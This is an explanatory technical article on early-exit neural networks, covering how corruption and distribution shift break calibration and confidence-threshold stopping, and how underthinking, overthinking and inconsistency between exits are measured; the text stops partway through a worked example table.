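# How distribution shift degrades calibration and makes confidence-based early exits in neural networks unreliable

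## Early-exit networks, confidence and calibration

An early-exit network can give an answer before its last layer. Most image classifiers send every input through the same stack of layers and give one answer at the end, so an easy photograph takes as much computation as a hard one. An early-exit network, which some papers call a multi-exit model, has classifiers, called exits, at several depths, including the last layer. The network computes an answer at the first exit and stops there if its confidence in that answer passes a preset threshold. Otherwise it continues to the next exit.

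Early exits save time and energy, as long as high confidence goes with correct answers. Noise, blur, fog and similar damage to an image weaken that connection, and the network may then stop at a wrong answer or keep computing after reaching a right one.

### Building the network

The stack of layers is called the backbone, and it usually follows a standard image classifier design such as VGG or ResNet. Engineers pick a few depths and attach a small classifier at each. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) attached six, at the layers closest to 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90% of the full network's computation. Each had a pooling step that shrinks the layer's output, then a single layer that produces one score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which serve as class probabilities. The extra classifiers add almost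 no computation, but they do take memory. A 56-layer ResNet grew from 0.9 to 1.6 million parameters.

There are two ways to train the exits. One freezes a finished backbone and trains only the added classifiers, which is quick and leaves the original answers untouched, but the early exits come out weak because nobody trained those layers to support a classification. The usual way is joint training, which adds up the losses of all $N$ exits and adjusts the whole network to reduce the sum:

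$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n L_n$$

Here $L_n$ is the cross-entropy loss at exit $n$, which grows as the probability that the exit assigns to the correct class falls, and $w_n$ is the weight of that exit. Researchers disagree about the weights. Kaya and colleagues started the weight of every internal exit at 0.01 and raised it to that exit's share of the total computation, so early exits counted for less. In *BranchyNet*, Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017) observed that giving early exits more weight made the later ones more accurate.

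BranchyNet, first presented in 2016, set the pattern for later work by combining side branches, a joint loss and a stopping rule with thresholds. Researchers had already added classifiers at middle layers, mostly to aid training. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, then found that a single classifier in the middle of an ordinary ResNet could cut the accuracy of the final one by up to 7%. They attributed this to the early classifier pushing the first layers to learn features that are useful immediately, at the expense of those that later layers need. Early layers also capture only fine detail, whereas classification needs coarse features of the whole image. Their MSDNet, a backbone designed for early exits, keeps coarse and fine features at every depth and connects each layer to all later ones.

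In 2019, Kaya and colleagues showed that ordinary backbones could do well with early exits. With joint training, their best internal exits beat the original network on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class image dataset, in all four designs they tried. Their result may conflict less than it seems to with that of Huang and colleagues, because Huang and colleagues had weighted the intermediate and final losses equally. Kaya and colleagues also introduced the term "overthinking", which they used broadly to cover any input a network could have classified correctly before its last layer.

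### The threshold rule

Confidence, in this literature, is the largest class probability in an exit's softmax output. If $f_k^m(x)$ is the probability that exit $m$ gives to class $k$ for input $x$, the network stops at the first exit where

$$\max_k f_k^m(x) > \tau$$

and returns the class with that largest probability. The number $\tau$ is the exit threshold. This is still the most common way to run an early-exit network, according to Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*.

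Take a photograph of a cat and a network with three exits and three classes. The probabilities below are invented.

| Exit | Computation used so far | Dog | Cat | Deer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the network continues past exit 1, stops at exit 2 and returns "cat". Skipping the remaining layers saves 45% of the computation. With a threshold of 0.9, the network runs to exit 3, returns the same answer and saves no computation. With a threshold of 0.45, it stops at exit 1 and returns "dog". A higher threshold generally improves accuracy but requires more computation. The rule does not use the true label, and confidence is the only available evidence that the answer is right.

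Papers differ on which answer to return when no exit passes the threshold. BranchyNet returns the last exit's answer. Kaya and colleagues return the most confident answer from any exit. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions* (Mehra, Seto and colleagues, 2022), the main study of early exits on corrupted images, does the same. The choice affects only inputs on which every exit is unsure, so it matters when comparing results on hard data.

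BranchyNet used another stopping signal, entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which depends on all the class probabilities $p_k$ and is low when one class has nearly all the probability. The network stops at the first exit where entropy is below that exit's limit. In the example, entropy falls from about 0.96 at exit 1 to 0.49 at exit 2 (with natural logarithms).

In *BERT Loses Patience*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020) attached a classifier to every layer of a language model and stopped when successive classifiers kept giving the same answer. A counter goes up by one each time an exit agrees with the one before it and returns to zero when they differ. The patience is the count needed to stop, so with a patience of six, seven exits in a row have to agree. The rule is meant to keep one overconfident exit from ending the computation alone. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks,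 the compact model ALBERT ran 1.57 times as fast under this rule, and its average score on the development data rose from 84.4 to 85.1. The entropy and softmax rules ran faster, at 1.88 and 1.95 times, but scored lower than the unmodified model on every task they could handle. Their extra speed explains part of the difference in scores, but on the two tasks where Zhou and colleagues plotted accuracy against speed, the patience rule was also more accurate at equal speed.

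### What early exits save, and where they run

The savings depend heavily on how easy the task is. When Teerapittayanon and colleagues added one early exit to LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, 94% of test images left at that exit, and the network ran 4.7 times as fast on a graphics processor with no loss of accuracy. With a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 41% of images left at the first exit, and the network ran 1.9 times as fast but lost about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

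Kaya and colleagues compared accuracy under fixed computation budgets. With at most half the ordinary network's computation, their jointly trained VGG-16 reached 93.2% on CIFAR-10, against 93.1% for the ordinary network. On Tiny ImageNet, it reached 56.2% with the same budget, below the ordinary network's 58.6%, and needed a budget of up to three quarters to exceed that accuracy. All these figures are for clean test images.

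Early-exit networks are well suited to small devices, which have limited battery power and memory. *Adaptive AI* (2026) describes a four-exit version of MobileNetV2, a compact image network, on the GAP9, a low-power chip for vision on edge devices. *Hardware-Algorithm Co-Optimization of Early-Exit Neural Networks for Multi-Core Edge Accelerators* (2025) reports that a joint search over exit placement, numerical precision and chip layout more than halved the energy-delay product on CIFAR-10, compared with networks without early exits.

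Early exits can also divide work between two machines. In *Hetero-SplitEE* (2025), a device answers when its confidence meets a threshold and otherwise sends the input to a server. Raising the threshold on CIFAR-100 made the combined system more accurate but slower, because it sent more inputs to the server. Language models use early exits too, and Kubaty and colleagues cite recent work that extends them to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

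### Calibration

Someone who sets a threshold of 0.9 presumably wants answers that are right at least nine times in ten. A network delivers this only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that confidence and accuracy agree: of the answers given at 90% confidence, 90% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

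where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Stricter and looser formal versions exist, and this one goes by the name of confidence calibration.

No finite test set has enough answers at exactly 0.873 confidence to check the condition point by point. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), therefore sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compares averages:

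$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{M} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_b) - \mathrm{conf}(B_b)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_b|$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of them that are right and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their average confidence. Suppose an exit gives 100 answers. Forty have confidence of at most 0.5, with an average of 0.40, and 14 of them are right, which is 35%. The other sixty average 0.90, and 45 of them are right, or 75%. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.15, so

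$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.11$$

or 11%. In both bins the exit is overconfident. ECE drops the sign of the gap, however, and an underconfident exit could score the same 11% while having the opposite effect on when the network stops.

Some papers, including Mehra and colleagues', report root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares each gap before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count more. The example has an RMS error of about 12%. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) notes that averaging absolute gaps never gives a larger error than RMS. That paper also sets bin edges based on the data, whereas Guo and colleagues space them equally, so ECE and RMS figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

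Each exit in an early-exit network has its own calibration error. Researchers normally compute this error over all inputs, but in deployment a later exit receives only the inputs on which the earlier exits were unsure. Even if the measured error is zero at every exit, a later exit can still be miscalibrated on the inputs it receives.

Modern networks tend to be overconfident even on clean data. Guo and colleagues found that LeNet's average confidence on CIFAR-100 closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but heavily overconfident, with an ECE of 16.5%. Across their datasets, ECE was typically between 4 and 10%. Greater depth, greater width and batch normalisation (a standard step that rescales signals inside the network) were all associated with worse calibration. By their account, once a large network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly,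 training keeps raising its confidence because that is the only way left to reduce the training loss.

The standard repair is temperature scaling. It divides all the logits $z_k$ by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $\hat{q}$ is the new confidence. A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and one below 1 sharpens them. To fit $T$, engineers freeze the network and choose the value that gives the correct labels of a held-out validation set the highest likelihood, which takes a fraction of a second. On the 110-layer ResNet this one number brought the ECE down from 16.5% to 1.3%.

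Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number. This keeps the logits in the same order, so the class with the largest probability stays the same and accuracy doesn't change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) therefore uses it to remove general over- or underconfidence when comparing models.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the class predicted at any single exit, but it can change which exit an early-exit network uses. For example, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.84, or 0.63 with $T = 2$. If the threshold is 0.8, the network would stop at this exit without scaling, but with scaling it continues to the next exit, which may predict a different class. Temperature scaling can therefore change both how much computation the whole network uses and how accurate it is.

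### Distribution shift and the corruption benchmarks

Guo and colleagues state that all such repairs assume the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tuned on and the data it is used on. The cause might be a new camera, a different season or a narrow choice of training pictures. A corruption is a change to an input, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that leaves its correct label the same. The correct label for a picture of a cat is still "cat" when fog is added, so any drop in accuracy is due to the model rather than the labels.

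The standard tests come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They define corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over a set of corruptions. Work on adversarial examples instead concerns the worst case, a small change that an attacker has fitted to one particular classifier. Their main test set, ImageNet-C, is based on the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. It applies fifteen types of corruption at five levels of severity, producing 75 corrupted versions.

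| Family | Corruption types | Examples of everyday causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Ice on a lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Enlarging a small image, lossy storage |

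The benchmark also includes one extra corruption type per family for further experiments, which is why papers refer to fifteen main corruptions. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same fifteen types and five severities to the 10,000 test images in each CIFAR dataset, which are only 32 by 32 pixels.

Hendrycks and Dietterich intend these images for testing only and discourage training on them. Networks trained on one distortion tend to improve on that distortion but gain little on others. Even fine-tuning on one kind of blur does not carry over to other blurs. The corruptions are also artificial, generated by a program and mostly applied one at a time, whereas a photo taken in a snowstorm may combine motion blur, poor light and compression.

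A single average also hides wide variation across types of corruption. On ImageNet-C, which uses the older network AlexNet as its baseline, a 50-layer ResNet made 57% as many errors as AlexNet when the brightness changed and 89% as many under frosted-glass blur.

Overall, corruptions greatly reduce accuracy. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), a paper on training networks to withstand corruptions, cites a rise in the error of modern classifiers from 22% on clean ImageNet images to 64% on ImageNet-C. In Mehra and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of an ordinary 56-layer ResNet fell from 91.2% on CIFAR-10 to 66.7% on CIFAR-10-C. They trained their early-exit networks on clean images too, and set aside 5,000 of those images to choose the exit thresholds.

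## How corrupted inputs separate confidence from correctness

Lower accuracy makes a confidence threshold unreliable only when confidence doesn't fall to match. If an exit's accuracy and confidence fell together on blurred images, fewer answers would pass a threshold of 0.9, but those that did would still be right at least nine times in ten. The only drawback would be extra computation. In practice, confidence stops matching accuracy on corrupted inputs, partly because corruption changes the features inside the network and partly because calibration is an average.

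### How corruption moves the features

An exit reaches its answer in two steps. The layers below it turn the image into a list of numbers $h$, the features. The exit's classifier then computes a logit for each class $k$ as a weighted sum:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_k$ and offsets $b_k$ so that clean images get high logits for their correct classes. The formula also gives logits for features unlike those of any training image, and it has no term for how unusual the features are. Confidence depends only on how far the largest logit exceeds the others.

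In a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, the score $s$, defined as the cat logit minus the dog logit, determines both the answer and the confidence. The softmax probability of "cat" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose a clean photograph of a dog has a score of −2, and blur raises the score by changing the photograph's features.

| Change in score | New score | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
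| None (clean image) | −2 | Dog | 0.88 |
| +1 | −1 | Dog | 0.73 |
| +4 | +2 | Cat | 0.88 |
| +8 | +6 | Cat | 0.998 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the network stops early on the clean image and returns "dog". After a change of 1, the answer is still right, but its confidence is below the threshold, so the network continues past the exit. A change of 4 moves the features across the class boundary into a region where the classifier has learned to predict "cat" with high confidence. The network stops early again and returns "cat" with the same confidence it had in "dog" on the clean image. A larger change in the same direction raises its confidence in "cat" to nearly 1.

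Temperature scaling does not help here. A temperature of 2 halves every score, so the clean dog and the dog mistaken for a cat both drop from 0.88 to 0.73. No other temperature separates them either. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a study of confidence on degraded images, makes the general point that temperature scaling redistributes probability but cannot create a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A higher temperature could still lower average confidence on blurred images to match their average accuracy, but engineers choose the temperature on clean images, where most large scores belong to right answers.

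Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, measured how far real features drift. They passed clean images and their corrupted copies through the same frozen vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. At each depth $l$ they computed the relative drift

$$\delta_l = \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_l(x_i') - h_l(x_i) \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert h_l(x_i) \rVert}$$

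where $x_i$ is a clean image, $x_i'$ its corrupted copy and $h_l$ the features at that depth, averaged over the image's patches. They then averaged the drift over all depths.

Drift and error rate both rose with corruption severity. Across the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, their correlation was 0.73 on CIFAR-100-C and 0.78 on ImageNet-C. To remove the shared effect of severity, Sabour and colleagues also subtracted the average for each severity level, which lowered the correlations to 0.63 and 0.53. These figures are uncertain because there are only fifteen corruption types (the 95% interval for ImageNet-C runs from 0.19 to 0.77), but severity alone does not explain the link.

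Their correlations concern errors, not confidence, and their calibration figures show that confidence can be too high or too low. At the highest severity on ImageNet-C, the transformer classified 53.1% of motion-blurred images correctly, with an ECE of only 2.7%. It classified more foggy images correctly, 65.7%, but its ECE was 48.1%. Overconfidence cannot explain all of that, because full confidence in every answer would have produced an ECE of only 34.3%. At least part of the calibration error, and probably most of it, came from right answers with low confidence. An early-exit network that behaved this way in fog would keep computing after reaching many right answers.

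An encoder whose features change little under corruption can still make many confident errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 frozen image encoders on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. Encoders pretrained on such pictures had more stable features than those pretrained on everyday photographs. The similarity between their clean and corrupted features was about 0.82, against 0.61, on a scale where 1 means an identical arrangement. Yet they lost as much accuracy, and they made more than twice as many confident errors on images whose features had moved by more than the median amount (14% of test images against 6%). Lehmann and colleagues suggest that rigid features hold confidence roughly constant while the information needed for the task disappears, but they present this as a hypothesis because their evidence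 is correlational. If they are right, the amount of drift matters less than whether confidence falls along with accuracy.

### Why calibration depends on the mix of images

Calibration can fail even if the network doesn't change, because it describes a population of images rather than any single one. Lehmann and colleagues write that it constrains confidence "only on average". In their extreme example, a classifier that assigns every image the same base rates can be perfectly calibrated, although its confidence gives no information about which answers are right.

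Suppose an exit gives confidence 0.9 to two kinds of image. On the first kind, say sharp pictures of whole animals, it is right 98% of the time. On the second, say pictures in which the animal is hard to make out, it is right 50% of the time. If a share $\pi$ of the images are of the first kind, accuracy at this confidence is

$$0.98\,\pi + 0.50\,(1-\pi)$$

In this example, an early exit reports a confidence of 0.9 on both easy and hard images, but classifies 98% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly. Clean validation data has five easy images for every hard one, so overall accuracy is 90% and the exit is perfectly calibrated at 0.9. When corruption makes many images hard to read and the mix becomes one easy image for every three hard ones, accuracy falls to 62%. Only the mix has changed, since the network, its confidence and its accuracy on each kind of image are the same as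 before.

A threshold of 0.85 accepts all these answers, so their error rate rises from 10% to 38%. Someone with labelled corrupted images could refit the temperature so that 0.9 became 0.62, which would restore calibration on the new mix. But then none of these answers would pass the threshold, and the network would continue on every image, including those it already classifies correctly 98% of the time. Recalibration corrects the average confidence but doesn't separate those images from the ones the network classifies less reliably, which the stopping rule must do to work.

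The fixed accuracies are a simplification, because real corruption also moves features and may push accuracy on the second kind of image well below 50%. The two explanations are compatible, since drift is one way an image passes from the first kind to the second.

### From the 2019 benchmark to newer models

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of confidence estimates under distribution shift. For images, they trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. They tested both on 16 corruption types at five severities, or 80 corrupted test sets per dataset. The methods they compared included an unmodified network, temperature scaling fitted on clean validation data, and an ensemble that averages the class probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points.

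| ECE over the corrupted test sets | Unmodified | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling helped on these images. On CIFAR-10 it cut the median ECE by more than half, and it left the network well calibrated under mild corruption. The benefit shrank as severity rose, and on the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 test sets the ECE was still 18% or more. Ovadia and colleagues also simulated shift on a dataset of advertising clicks by randomly replacing some input categories. There, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%. Good calibration on clean test data did not usually carry over to shifted data.

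Ensembles did best overall. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption, so size alone does not explain the result. Independently trained networks presumably make different mistakes on unfamiliar images, so averaging them lowers the confidence of the wrong answers. An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the computation of one. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but even a fivefold increase is hard to accept in a system designed to save computation.

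Newer experiments confirm that calibration error grows with corruption severity. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, measured the error at each severity level for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100-C. They fitted every calibration correction on clean images only.

| ECE by severity | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
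| Uncorrected | 10.8% | 15.7% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| One temperature | 9.4% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.9% | 23.6% | 29.3% |
| Temperature set by rank | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4.2% | 5.4% | 7.2% | 9.9% |

A single temperature barely helped this model even on clean images, so corruption is not the only reason for the poor results in the middle row. A single temperature can work far better on clean data. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports a drop from 17.1 to 2.3% for a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100.

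The last row shows the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, which gives each image its own temperature based on where its confidence ranks among the clean calibration images. Low-ranking images get a higher temperature. They argue that corruption often changes confidence values while roughly preserving their order. Their result limits the case against calibrating on clean data, because a correction fitted without any corrupted images removed more than two thirds of the error at every severity. The remaining error still rose more than fourfold between clean images and the highest severity. A rule based on rank also cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same logits.

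Results also vary between models. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) found that for transformers, temperature scaling often worsened calibration on several corruption types, including shot noise, snow and JPEG compression. Sabour and colleagues tested a transformer of the same design as Chakraborty's on the same benchmark and measured an uncorrected ECE of 10.1% at the highest severity, compared with Chakraborty's 33.0%. Some newer models keep much of their calibration under corruption, but the network's design evidently does not determine which ones.

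In the satellite experiments, neither temperature scaling nor an ensemble made up for the damage. Lehmann and colleagues built their ensemble from five classifiers on top of the same frozen features, whereas Ovadia's consisted of ten whole networks. Classifiers that receive the same drifted features probably make the same mistakes. The exits of one network also share most of their layers, so agreement among them is weaker evidence that a prediction is correct than agreement among separate networks.

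In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied networks that keep adjusting themselves to the unlabelled images they meet in use. They tested TENT, a method that updates a network to lower the entropy of its predictions, which generally makes it more confident. On CIFAR-10-C, they measured calibration error separately for right and wrong answers, and both errors rose as the corruption became more severe.

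Among right answers, accuracy is 100%, so the calibration error is the amount by which average confidence falls short of 100%. Among wrong answers, accuracy is zero, so the error equals average confidence. A rise in both errors therefore means that the network became less confident in its right answers and more confident in its wrong ones. A network with early exits would then stop early on more wrong answers and continue past more right ones.

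However, the networks in that test were adapting as they ran, and adaptation can itself cause overconfidence. Nam and colleagues found that under Gaussian noise alone, calibration error tripled between the start and end of adaptation. Adaptation may explain some of the confidence in wrong answers, but it is unlikely to explain the falling confidence in right ones, since TENT pushes confidence up.

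They also ran a network without adaptation through the fifteen corruption types in turn. ECE was about 20% on both the first and the last thousand images, but the gap between confidence and accuracy varied across confidence levels in markedly different ways in the two sets. So a correction that suits one corruption may be wrong for the next, even when the ECE is the same.

### Stopping at the first confident answer

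All these measurements come from networks that make a single prediction at the final layer. In an early-exit network, each exit is another chance to stop on a confident but wrong prediction. A clinical trial has the same problem if its analysts check the data repeatedly and stop at the first significant result.

Let $e$ be the chance that an exit gives a wrong answer with confidence above the threshold. If the $n$ exits err independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

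$$1-(1-e)^n$$

If a network has six exits and each has an independent 5% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes the confidence threshold, the chance that at least one does is 26%. If corruption raises the chance at each exit to 15%, the total rises to 62%. To hold the total at 5%, each exit would need a chance of about 0.85%, which requires a much stricter threshold than a designer would choose by looking at one exit alone.

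Assuming independence is a simplification, because exits share layers and neighbouring exits are likely to misclassify the same images. The totals would be 5% and 15% if all six exits erred on the same images, and 30% and 90% if no two erred on the same image. Real networks lie between these limits. The patience rule, which waits for successive exits to agree, guards against isolated mistakes but not against mistakes that neighbouring exits share.

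The formula also leaves out right answers, which can end the computation before a confident mistake occurs. Let $c$ be the chance that an exit is confidently right. Still assuming independence, the chance that the network stops on a wrong answer is

$$\frac{e}{e+c}\,\bigl[1-(1-e-c)^n\bigr]$$

Suppose each exit is confidently wrong with probability $e$ and confidently right with probability $c$, independently of the other exits. With invented values of $e = 0.05$ and $c = 0.45$ for clean images, a network with six exits stops on a wrong answer about 10% of the time. If corruption changes the values to 0.15 and 0.25, the rate rises to about 36%. For images on which no exit is ever confidently right, the same two values of $e$ give rates of about 26% and 62%, and each additional exit adds a chance to stop wrongly but none to stop rightly. Corruption makes such images more common.

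### What the later exits receive

Because later exits receive only the images on which earlier ones were unsure, calibration over the whole validation set need not hold for them. For exit $m$, the condition that matters in use is

$$P(\hat{Y}_m = Y \mid \hat{P}_m = p,\ \hat{P}_1 \le \tau,\ \dots,\ \hat{P}_{m-1} \le \tau) = p$$

where $\hat{Y}_m$ is the answer at exit $m$, $\hat{P}_m$ its confidence and $\tau$ the exit threshold.

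Even without distribution shift, an exit can be much less accurate at a given confidence on the images that reach it than on the whole validation set. Suppose the second exit would give confidence 0.9 to 600 clean validation images of the two kinds in the earlier example, 500 of them easy (98% right) and 100 hard (50% right). Its accuracy on all 600 is 90%, which matches its confidence. But if the first exit has already stopped on 90% of the easy images and 10% of the hard ones, only 50 easy and 90 hard images reach the second exit. It gets 94 of these 140 right, so its accuracy in use is 67% at the same confidence.

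An engineer could calibrate the second exit only on the images that the first one passes on, which would give its answers a confidence of 0.67. This works as long as the first exit keeps passing on the same mix of easy and hard images. Changing the first exit's threshold alters the mix, and corruption alters it in ways that are hard to predict. If fog lowers the first exit's confidence so that it stops on only half of the easy images, 250 easy and 90 hard ones move on. The second exit is right on 85% of them, so a confidence of 0.67 is too low. If noise instead turns 200 of the easy images into hard ones and the first exit stops on easy and hard images at the same rates as before, 30 easy and 270 hard images move on, and 0.67 is too high because accuracy is only 55%.

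## Measuring underthinking, overthinking and inconsistency between exits

An early-exit network can return a wrong answer even when one of its exits has the right one. It underthinks if it stops before reaching that exit, and overthinks if it continues past it and returns a wrong answer from a later exit. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish these two errors from each other or from failures on images that no exit can classify. Counting them separately helps in choosing the exit threshold, because underthinking calls for a higher threshold and overthinking often calls for a lower one.

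### Wasteful and destructive overthinking

Kaya and colleagues use "overthinking" in a wide sense, for any case where an exit before the last one is already right. Overthinking is wasteful because the remaining layers do unnecessary work, and it is also destructive if the last exit then gets the input wrong. To measure both effects, they worked out what would happen if every image left at the first exit that classified it correctly.

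| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that don't need the full network | 95% | 81% | 69% |
| Computation saved by stopping at the first right answer | 73% | 55% | 40% |
| Accuracy lost to destructive overthinking | 4 points | 13 points | 14 points |

The last row is the share of images that at least one exit classifies correctly, minus the share that the last exit does.

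Their main example was a frozen VGG-16 with added exits, tested on Tiny ImageNet. The last exit was right on 59% of the test images, but at least one exit was right on 75%. On the remaining 16%, therefore, an earlier exit was right and the last exit was wrong. These images made up about two fifths of the last exit's errors. The highest proportion among their networks was about half.

A confidence threshold recovered little of this. The best threshold raised the frozen VGG-16's accuracy to 60.4%, less than two points above the original. Correct early answers that later become wrong have an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers. Most thresholds high enough to keep the network from exiting on wrong answers will therefore also keep it from exiting on these correct ones.

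Kaya and colleagues found 46 images that only the first exit classified correctly. They suggest that later layers pick up fine details that mislead the network. In one case, the first exit recognised a banana by its overall shape, while the last one focused on its exposed tip and classified it as "ice cream". They offer this explanation as a hypothesis, based on a few selected pictures.

They also tested a network with a backdoor, a hidden rule planted during training to make it answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of an image. On CIFAR-10 images with the square, accuracy was still 87% at the fourth exit but fell to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the last. Early exits with a confidence threshold of 0.8 brought accuracy back to 84%, because the correct answers had high enough confidence to pass the threshold before later layers changed them.

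More recent work has found destructive overthinking in language models. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025), models received misleading material along with the question. On most of the datasets, stopping at an intermediate layer gave more accurate answers than running the whole model.

### Definitions for any stopping rule

Destructive overthinking is measured by comparing earlier exits with the last one, but an early-exit network often answers from an intermediate exit. Mehra and colleagues therefore compare the exit that a stopping rule chooses with the oracle exit, the first one that classifies the input correctly.

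Let $A$ be all the inputs in a test set and $O$ the solvable ones, those that at least one exit classifies correctly. For an input $x$ with true label $y$, let $f^i(x)$ be the class that exit $i$ predicts, $\ell^*(x,y)$ the oracle exit, and $\ell_\tau(x)$ the exit whose answer the network returns at threshold $\tau$. The underthinking set is

$$UT(\ell_\tau) = \{x \in O : \ell_\tau(x) < \ell^*(x,y)\}$$

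and the overthinking set is

$$OT(\ell_\tau) = \{x \in O : \ell_\tau(x) > \ell^*(x,y) \ \text{and}\ f^{\ell_\tau(x)}(x) \neq y\}$$

A network underthinks an input if it answers from an exit before the oracle exit, the first one that is right, so its answer is always wrong. It overthinks an input if it answers from an exit after the oracle exit and gets it wrong. A network that always answers from its last exit cannot underthink, and the inputs it overthinks are exactly those that Kaya and colleagues count as destructive. From here on, "overthinking" has the narrower meaning defined here. Research on language models, such as *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), also uses these two words to describe the length of a model's written reasoning.

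Both sets depend on the stopping rule. Inconsistency, Mehra and colleagues' third measure, depends only on the network. It counts inputs that one exit classifies correctly and a later exit gets wrong. As a share of all inputs, the inconsistency of exit $i$ is

$$I_i = \frac{|\{x \in A : f^i(x) = y \ \text{and}\ f^j(x) \neq y \ \text{for some}\ j > i\}|}{|A|}$$

Their wording could also mean dividing by the number of inputs that exit $i$ gets right, which would give larger values. Either way, an input counts even if a later exit gets it right again.

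Inconsistency between exits limits how much a network can overthink, since an overthought input must have been classified correctly at one exit and incorrectly at a later one. In *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often MSDNet, the backbone designed for early exits, never loses a correct answer after finding one. Subtracting their figures from 100% gives the share of inputs that lose a correct answer: 8.2% on CIFAR-10, 29.2% on CIFAR-100 and 15.1% on ImageNet. These percentages are the most that network could overthink on those clean test images under any stopping rule.

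Measuring inconsistency requires true labels. Kaya and colleagues had proposed a score for disagreement between exits that does not, which they call confusion. It adds up the distances between the last exit's class probabilities and those of each earlier exit:

$$\sum_{i} \lVert p_{\text{last}}(x) - p_i(x) \rVert_1$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the list of probabilities from exit $i$. On Tiny ImageNet, only 5.5% of the VGG-16's wrong answers had a lower confusion score than its average right answer. By contrast, 24% of the wrong answers had a higher confidence than the average right one. Disagreement between exits was therefore the better warning of an error. It cannot tell the network when to stop early, however, because computing it requires the last exit.

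### The accuracy gap

The two sets account exactly for the difference between the accuracy that a network achieves and the accuracy it would have if it always stopped at the oracle exit. Every solvable input is either underthought, overthought or classified correctly. Unsolvable inputs, called futile, are wrong wherever the network stops. The number of right answers is therefore $|O| - |UT| - |OT|$. The oracle gets all of $O$ right, so

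$$\text{oracle accuracy} - \text{achieved accuracy} = \frac{|O|}{|A|} - \frac{|O| - |UT| - |OT|}{|A|} = \frac{|UT| + |OT|}{|A|}$$

As an example, take ten images and a network with three exits.

| Number of images | Oracle exit | Network answers from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Right |
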